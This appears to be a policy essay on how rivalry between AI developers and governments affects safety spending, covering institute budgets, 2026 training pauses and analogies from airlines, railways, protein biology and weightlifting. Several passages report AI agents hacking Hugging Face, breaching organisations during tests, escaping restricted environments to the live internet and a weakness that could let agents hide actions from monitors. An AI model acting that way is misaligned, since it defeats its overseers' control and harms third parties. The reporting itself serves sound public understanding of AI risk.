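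Other governments have copied Britain's AI safety institute without matching its budget. In October 2024, Britain's institute had about £50 million a year, while most others had around $10 million. According to CFG, some countries joined the international network of institutes before they had announced detailed plans for their own. Singapore created its institute by renaming an existing centre. Australia later committed A$29.9 million in new money to an institute, far less than the £100 million Britain started with. A government that wants to look as responsible as its peers can do so without spending much, because outsiders notice whether an institute exists before they ask how many people work there.

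Britain's aim of leading on AI safety seems to have increased government funding for it. A country can lead in testing AI models even if it cannot build models that match American or Chinese ones. When the Treasury announced the extra £120 million, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a new AI Biosecurity Lab would help Britain lead the world in AI safety and security. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for a larger AISI budget and called the institute one of Britain's most credible contributions to international AI.

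However, Britain had the same ambition in 2025, when it planned to cut the institute's budget. The difference in 2026 was a series of accidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, and mentions that AI had just exposed critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The same budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents caused by rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Fear of the technology therefore explains the timing better than rivalry with another country, though the wish to lead may have affected how the government responded.

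### Using the race to ask for safety money

American supporters of the institute have cited the rivalry with China, or at least the wish to stay ahead, in asking for more money. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), addressed to the leaders of the congressional committees that write the budget, calls funding for NIST's work on AI testing and security critically important to maintaining the American edge.

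One proposal would increase the institute's budget tenfold. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish the institute in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the funding would be $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Obernolte argues that federal standards will help America stay in the lead for years. A $100 million budget would exceed the £60 million (about $80 million) that Britain had planned for its own institute, but perhaps not the larger budget Britain has since promised.

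Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. According to Vedomosti's headline, the Republicans behind it are trying to lock in weak regulation before Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. The United States could spend ten times as much on testing AI while requiring less of the companies that build it. Safety investment could then rise or fall, depending on how much those companies did voluntarily.

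The November elections may matter more than any comparison with China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That month, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which wants to limit AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

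### The accord and the dialogue with China

In two agreements of September 2026, governments and companies responded to AI's risks without committing public money. In the first, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the six companies promised dedicated safety teams and an independent committee to oversee them, in addition to the controls and audits mentioned earlier. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties.

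By early December the companies had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and they wanted the committee to meet and judge by 31 January 2027 whether everyone had complied, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies would presumably pay for this themselves, since the reported terms include no public funding. In November the Associated Press found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

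The accord could even weaken the case for a public institute. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quotes Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn, who asks what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. Government testing is more independent, because a company can restrict an outside evaluator's access or stop using it. But a Congress looking for savings might accept the companies' auditors as a free substitute.

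The second agreement came out of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear whether that exchange took place or whether either government has given the dialogue a budget. Meetings and a hotline cost little, so if the dialogue affects safety spending, it will probably be by changing what each government believes about the other. If American officials learned that China was testing its models carefully, they would find it harder to argue that American caution only helps China.

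## What developers did about safety when rivals moved

Anthropic had $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The figures come from its IPO prospectus, one of the few documents in which auditors have checked a developer's accounts. But Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It told investors only that the work takes a lot of resources and that the returns are unclear.

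### Audited, self-reported and leaked figures

The best substitute for an audited figure is an estimate Anthropic published in September 2026. In a sampled week in July, safety took up about 6% of its research computing power, or 12% counting only research that AI did itself. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability research when the work helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that, according to the company, some safety research depends more on people than on computing power, and developers have no standard way to make these measurements.

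If Anthropic had used 6% of the computing power it bought in 2025 for safety, that share would have cost about $440 million. The real amount was probably much lower, because Anthropic also needs computing power to serve its customers. But even a quarter of $440 million, not counting salaries, would exceed the £60 million (about $80 million) a year that Britain had planned for its safety institute.

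Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* warns that the company's numbers would probably change if developers coordinated on slowing down. By Anthropic's account, then, how it runs its research depends partly on its rivals, though it does not say how the safety share would change.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power OpenAI uses to monitor its models, one type of safety work, at roughly 20% of that used for the monitored inference. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. If monitored inference took up 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use another 6%.

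In July 2023, OpenAI made an unrelated promise to give its new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was meant to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune magazine reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

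Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing power it promised would have been a smaller share of its total each year. A company with ten times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2023 could have met the promise with 2% of its total.

It is unclear how much rivals had to do with this. Chips were scarce and OpenAI needed them to serve ChatGPT's users, which could explain the refusals without any race. Altman's own priorities may also have mattered. When the New Yorker asked him why so many safety researchers had left, he said his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

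| Measure | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's operating expenses, 2025 | $12.65bn | Company accounts in its prospectus |
| Anthropic's total safety spending | Not disclosed | – |
| Safety share of Anthropic's research computing, one week in July 2026 | About 6%, or 12% for research by AI | Self-reported |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors | Self-reported |
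| Anthropic engineers moved to safety and security, late 2026 | Dozens, with over 100 more staff to follow | Self-reported |
| Computing power for OpenAI's superalignment team | Less than the promised 20% | Leaked by unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's testing time, April 2025 | Days, down from months | Leaked by unnamed sources |

### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the latest independent assessment of AI developers. Seven experts graded the practices of nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Since the previous winter, OpenAI had dropped from a C+ and Meta had risen from a D. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

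The companies with some of the most advanced models therefore got the best grades, as one would expect if being behind made developers less careful. But leading companies also have more money for safety, and the index partly rewards openness, so a developer that does careful work in private would score badly. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places.

The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its reviewers could decide how much weight to give each indicator. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the pauses and delays described below.

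The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts". Some of the new promises, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, have clauses that depend on what competitors do. This is good evidence that developers want to be free to respond to rivals, but it doesn't show that any of them has since tested a model less.

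### Shorter tests and a "code red"

The strongest case of reduced effort comes from April 2025, after DeepSeek released R1 in January and Google released a strong new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March. The Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities. Testers previously had months, including six months for GPT-4. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

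The newspaper's sources blamed the shorter testing on pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain some of the reduction, and a company that releases several models a year cannot spend six months testing each one unless it tests them in parallel. But one GPT-4 tester recalled that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them.

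OpenAI was not consistently less careful that year. In July 2025 it postponed a model that anyone could download, and Altman said the company wanted more safety checks because it could not take the model back after release. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* also quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark, who called the model phenomenal but wanted more time to perfect it, so the delay may have been partly about quality.

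The "code red" of December 2025 is weaker evidence than it sounds. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, Altman warned staff that OpenAI's revenue growth could slow to 5–10% in 2026, according to Banker's *Успехът на Google на пазара на AI забавя плановете на OpenAI* (2025), which relays a report by The Information. He admitted that OpenAI had lost its technological lead and urged staff to speed up basic research on superintelligence, even if the company temporarily fell behind in other areas.

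The code red came a few weeks later. The projects that OpenAI is known to have set aside for it were all commercial products, and the reports mention no cut in safety work. A rival's success changed OpenAI's priorities within weeks. It might also have taken time away from safety work if researchers had to support a faster release, but there is no direct evidence of this.

| Rival's move | What OpenAI did | Source | Another explanation |
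|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, early 2025 | Cut testing from months to days | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times | Automated tests and more frequent releases |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Put ChatGPT ahead of other products | Leaked memos | Ordinary product competition, with no known safety cut |

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In 2026 several developers slowed down even though their rivals were still advancing. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release.

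| Developer and date | What it held back | Stated reason or trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training |
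| Meta, by mid-September | A Muse model | Safety and security concerns | – |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model had got onto the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | To improve safeguards, with no incident | At least six weeks |

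None of these was a complete stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that during its summer pause it continued smaller training runs and resumed some other research under stricter controls. It also moved safety research into its new, more secure systems first, so the pause may have temporarily favoured safety work over other research.

OpenAI spent very little on the investigation for a company of its size. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay mattered more than the money. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company also acknowledged that its September pause had set it back competitively.

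OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October. Before restarting, it had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. One of those weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors.

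Anthropic used its November delay to move dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Smaller research projects continue, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time.

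### Why did they slow down?

Incidents are the best explanation for most of these decisions. OpenAI's two pauses both followed incidents involving its own models, and it lifted the second after fixing the problems it had found. It paused alone, which it should have been reluctant to do if rivals' behaviour had mattered most. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in its headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause as OpenAI had. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed narrower halts of its own, which also followed incidents involving its models.

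This also gives little support to the idea that one developer's caution spreads to others. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when a company credibly commits to moving more cautiously. But a two-week pause is a weak commitment, so it doesn't test the model well.

Law probably played a smaller part in the pauses, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said a regulator had ordered it to pause. Law could matter more for releases. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, the US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security, and later restricted OpenAI's Sol model. After that, developers had a commercial reason not to release a model that officials might block.

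Developers also have a reputational reason to worry about one another's safety. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that delays a model after a scandal may be protecting its sales as well as the public. Meta's delay is especially hard to interpret because Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it while arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and it helped his case that companies can regulate themselves.

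A comfortable lead is the least convincing explanation for Anthropic's six-week delay. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because users disliked several of its models. Money may have helped more, since Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay.

That delay is the hardest to attribute to an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei insisted it was proactive. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November, so part of the delay might have happened anyway. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, according to UA.News, though a broker also recommended them and they joined a major stock index the same day.

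Anthropic had also chosen caution before it had any products to protect. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before Claude reached the public. Anthropic's delay did not prevent a commercial race, and it let OpenAI become the best-known company in the industry.

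### Slower, if everyone else is

Developers have paused alone, but they mostly want any lasting slowdown to bind their rivals too. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Anthropic argued the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. OpenAI endorsed a similar option, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these offers depended on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

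Employees made a similar request in July. In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the United States to find a way to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter later passed 1,300 signatures, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By asking the government to act, the signatories avoided saying whether their own employers should slow down alone.

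In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. He argued that no developer should keep scaling up at maximum speed, as Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported. On 12 September came Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps:

1. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees.
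2. Industry and democratic governments would jointly control the pace of AI.
3. The United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step of the plan by itself, which was to accept outside evaluators. Evaluators make a company easier to check but do not necessarily slow it down. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepted the evaluators but wanted the rest of the plan to apply across the industry. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay.

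*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their agreement was limited, however. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought companies could pace AI safely on their own, while Zuckerberg preferred to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

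In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted a law to slow development. The law would make developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human help. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

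Anthropic has voluntarily accepted about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it wants a law to impose on everyone, which gives a rough idea of how much its caution depends on others. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic calls its 14-day delay an experiment and may extend it, and because it had also postponed its next model by at least six weeks.

OpenAI replied with its own proposal later that day. Altman and Brockman wanted to limit how far AI could exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety methods improved. They also called for common standards, so that a company that spent longer on testing would not lose out to faster competitors. They did not explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

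UA.News sets out several objections to these calls. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is watching this debate closely. The journalist Reed Albergotti suggests that slowing down would help the developers financially, since each new model costs much more than the last. Huang disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but a slowdown would reduce his company's chip sales.

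Competition law could also prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down together, because the agreement might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for a law instead of making a private pact. They can still slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

### Days of safety work against months of lead

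How much a developer gives up by being careful depends on how long the safety work takes and how far ahead the developer is. In late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimated this loss in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and report what they find.

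Alexander guessed that such testing would cost a company $25 million a year, based on the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work. He expected a model like GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the rules that safety campaigners might ask for next.

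Alexander equated America's tenfold advantage over China in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If safety rules raised training costs by 2%, the computing advantage would fall to about 9.8 times.

One can convert this into time by assuming that computing power grows at a steady percentage rate. If a tenfold advantage is worth *T* days and safety raises costs by a fraction *c*, the time lost is

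*T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

| Extra cost of safety | Remaining computing advantage | Time lost if tenfold is worth one year | Time lost if it is worth two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, Alexander's estimate | 9.8 times | 3 days | 6 days |
| 20% | 8.3 times | 29 days | 58 days |
| Ten rules that each add 10% | 3.9 times | 5 months | 10 months |

By Alexander's estimate, safety rules would shorten a lead of at least a year by a few days. The middle row shows what would happen if all computing cost 20% more, as monitored inference does at OpenAI. This assumption is extreme because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything, but most of the lead would remain even then.

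The last row is based on an objection Alexander raises himself. He might be wrong by a factor of ten, and there might be ten such rules, in which case they could decide a close race. He answers that anyone so worried about the lead should care more about chips. He cites calculations from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about twice China's computing power. That would damage the lead far more than any safety law under discussion.

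He also thinks safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. Better security makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal models, and tracking where chips go would make them harder to smuggle. Careful testing could prevent an accident that might lead to much harsher rules. But he doesn't extend this argument to laws on matters such as discrimination, which he thinks could slow down the schools, hospitals and small companies that use AI. He thinks China hopes to win in the use of AI, so a government could protect its lead in models and still fall behind in using them.

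Delay is the weakest part of his estimate. His 1% figure came from conversations, and the events of 2026 suggest that real precautions can cause much longer delays. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and Anthropic's delay will last at least 42. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind. If each day of pausing delayed a developer's next model by a day, OpenAI would have lost about an eighth of that lead, and Anthropic would lose between a fifth and a quarter. These are probably overestimates, since both companies continued some research and Chinese developers learn partly from American releases.

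A six-week delay would hardly change either company's lead over Chinese developers, but it might erase one company's entire lead over the other, since the two seem able to change places within a few months. Anthropic had trouble keeping up with OpenAI over the summer, and by November Lotz was describing Anthropic as being at the forefront.

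## What other races and industries show

In some fields, researchers can measure competition and care more easily than in AI. Governments record railway accidents, weightlifters announce how much they will try to lift, and biologists deposit their results in a database that scores them for quality. These records show how people behave when a rival is close or when they fall short of a target. They are weaker evidence of how people would behave with a technology that could endanger everyone.

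### Targets set by comparison with peers

In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* that managers aim to meet a target rather than to make as much profit as possible. Managers look for changes when results fall short and mostly carry on as before when results exceed the target. The target depends on the firm's last target, its recent results and the results of comparable firms. Henrich Greve later studied how a firm's distance from its target affects its risk-taking.

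One can write the target as

*T* = *a* × last target + *b* × own last result + *c* × peers' last result

where *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Suppose an airline aimed for a 6% profit margin last year and made 4%, and that *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.3. If the airlines it watches made 8%, its new target is 6.2%. If it watches weaker airlines that made 2%, the target is 4.4%. A margin of 5% this year would then be a failure by the first comparison and a success by the second, although the airline has earned the same money.

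The theory therefore explains how the choice of rival can create a perceived gap. Its prediction about safety is less clear, because managers who miss a target usually become more willing to take risks, but those who fear for the firm's survival may become more cautious.

### Airlines that miss their targets

Airlines have to decide "how safe can we afford to be?" (INSEAD Knowledge, *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*). In *Safe or Profitable?*, Gaba and Greve (2019) studied how airlines decide whether to change their mix of aircraft after an accident. Replacing models with poor safety records costs money, so safety and profit conflict at least in the short term.

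Less profitable airlines changed their fleets more after accidents than highly profitable ones did, according to INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*. Gaba and Greve explain that when a firm misses several targets at once, managers worry about its survival and prioritize whichever goal seems more important to it. A struggling airline might not survive the loss of passengers that a second crash would bring.

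This finding is evidence against the idea that firms under pressure always cut safety. But fleet changes are an imperfect measure of caution, since a weak airline might also sell aircraft to raise cash. The finding also applies only after an accident has made the danger obvious. The closest parallel in AI is when OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. We can infer little from it about what a developer does when a rival releases a better model and nothing has gone wrong.

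Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) reached a different result by counting accidents at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, The Daily Universe reported in *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). According to BYU, accident risk was highest when an airline was very close to its financial target and fell as its results moved further above or below that target.

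A manager slightly short of a target may be able to reach it by cutting maintenance or training, while one far below it cannot and one far above it doesn't need to. This is only a possible explanation, but it resembles the reasoning in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a laggard gambles only if it has a real chance of winning. If it is right, a developer that had almost caught up with a rival would be most tempted to shorten its tests.

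Madsen's result and Gaba and Greve's can both be right, because an airline might take more risks near its target and still react strongly to a crash. Neither result carries over easily to AI. A crash kills an airline's own customers and makes the news within hours, and regulators can ground the airline's planes. An AI developer that skips a test may see no consequences for months, and most of the harm may fall on people who aren't its customers. Both studies also measure how far airlines were from their profit goals, which depend only partly on what rivals earn.

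### Railways that learn from other railways' accidents

A firm can also set itself a target for safety. In *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) used accident costs from 1975 to 2001 to examine how the largest American freight railroads learned from accidents. They found that a railroad learned more from its own operations and accidents when its accident rate was close to its target, and more from other railroads' experience when the rate was well above or below it.

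A railroad with an unusually bad record may look to other railroads for lessons because its own methods are failing. The reason is less obvious for a railroad with an unusually good record, but it may have the time and money to look for new ideas. In both cases the comparison changed where companies looked for lessons, which is different from changing how much they spent on safety.

Railroads had many accidents to learn from. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* lists four ways a company can learn from failures: analysing its own, copying how others responded to theirs, adopting an outside agency's recommendations after a particular accident, or following new rules based on accidents across the industry. AI developers have much less to learn from because they have had few serious incidents and can keep many details private, although METR and Redwood Research did investigate the Hugging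 Face attack. An AI developer that explains a failure may also reveal how its model works, whereas a railroad could copy another's track inspections without giving away anything valuable.

### Biologists who fear being beaten to a result

The best evidence that competition reduces care comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores them on objective measures such as resolution (how much detail is visible in the experimental data).

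In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) analysed 20,434 of these structures. They used what scientists already knew about each protein, such as its type, the species it came from and the number of earlier papers on it, to predict how often other researchers would cite the result. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

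Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on the promising proteins, although the chance of a race was still only around 10%. Scientists finished these projects about two and a half months sooner, when a typical project took 1.8 years. Their results were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

To test whether promising proteins are simply harder to study, Hill and Stein controlled for the size of each structure, which reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. The difference in quality also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing popular topics cannot fully explain it. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

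Hill and Stein's most convincing test compares other scientists with structural genomics groups, which governments and other funders pay to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to worry about coming first. As proteins became more promising, quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations for the structural genomics groups and 0.65 for the others. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the two declines should be the same. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition.

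Structural genomics groups spent nearly two months longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while other scientists spent about two and a half months less on the promising ones.

| Comparison | Effect on time | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising proteins against unpromising ones | 2.5 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural genomics groups | Over 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
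| Human proteins, which are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, against others | About 2 months faster | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Biologists told to imagine that a rival is likely, against those told it is unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

Protein structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein argue that scientists often do not know whether they have a rival, so they respond to how likely one seems. If so, the perceived threat matters more than the real one. But the evidence for lower quality then depends on indirect measures of competition, such as whether a protein is human, and those could affect quality in other ways.

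Hill and Stein ran an experiment in which they asked about 3,000 structural biologists to imagine a project, and 309 completed the survey. At random, some were told that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. In a larger version with 8,237 researchers from several sciences, expecting competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in most of them.

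The biologists cut their planned time by a third but their checks by only 3.4%. They may have expected to work harder or put other projects aside, or they may have been embarrassed to admit they would skip a check. An AI developer could similarly keep every test on its list but give its testers much less time.

In an earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention. People can therefore rush even when the winner does not take everything, as in the commercial market for AI.

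Later teams' improvements closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs roughly $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on the assumptions. AI developers can also fix many faults after release, but not if the first failure is a disaster.

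The study has other limits as evidence about AI. It shows what people do when they think a rival exists, but not whether they behave differently when ahead or behind, because teams rarely know how far others have got. Customers may also put less pressure on AI developers to slow down, since a model that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities may be just as good a product as a tested one, whereas a poor protein structure is a worse product.

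### Weightlifters who know exactly where they stand

In weightlifting, by contrast, everyone knows who is ahead. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two types of lift and announces the weight before each attempt. The final score is the sum of the athlete's best successful lift of each type. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the announced weights show how much risk each athlete is willing to take.

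In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) used 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the same athlete at different points in the same competition, so differences in boldness between athletes can't explain the results.

Weightlifters announced heavier weights as their rank fell from first to sixth, then lighter ones as it fell further. In sixth place, a lifter tried at least 1.8 kg more than in first, about half the usual increase between attempts. Between eleventh and seventeenth place, depending on the method, lifters again took no more risk than the leader. Genakos and Pagliero think risk-taking declines at lower ranks because lifters have less chance of catching the leaders.

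The distance to neighbouring rivals also affected risk-taking, even after Genakos and Pagliero accounted for rank. An athlete who was close behind the competitor above and well ahead of the one below tried 1.2 kg more than an athlete with close rivals on both sides. An athlete who was far behind the competitor above and only just ahead of the one below tried 1.2 kg less.

This is good evidence that people take more risk when they are behind but still have a chance. But the effect on failure was modest. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so 1.8 kg lowered it by about two points. Simpler calculations gave an increase of under 1 kg for sixth place, but Genakos and Pagliero prefer the larger estimate because it accounts for how earlier lifts affect an athlete's rank.

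An athlete attempting a given weight was at least 10% more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that psychological pressure hurts leaders' performance, since athletes also did worse at more prestigious competitions. A leader can therefore choose a cautious plan and still make more mistakes.

Results from other contests differ. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examined professional teams and found no support for the theory that teams take more risks when behind, and no sign that leaders tried harder or sabotaged their rivals. The weightlifters' behaviour may depend on the rules of their sport, just as behaviour in the laboratory contests described earlier depended on the payoffs.

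Weightlifting's rules are quite unlike the conditions in AI. A weightlifter who fails loses one attempt and hurts nobody else's chances. Athletes know their rivals' scores to the kilogram and how many attempts remain, while AI developers have to guess at their competitors' unreleased work. The rules also fix the reference group, because athletes compete only within their weight class.

### How states choose their peers

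Governments have more freedom to choose. Political scientists use "status" to mean the standing other states give a country, which may differ from its wealth or military power. In *Status Deficits and War*, Renshon (2016) argues that governments care most about their standing within a small group of peers, not their rank in the world.

He identifies these groups from countries' behaviour instead of their speeches. He runs an algorithm on a network of diplomatic ties to sort countries into communities with many ties inside each one and few between them. He then looks for status deficits, where a country gets less recognition than it might expect. For example, a country that ranks third in its community in material power but eighth in recognition has a deficit of five places. The same country could have a surplus if it were in a different community.

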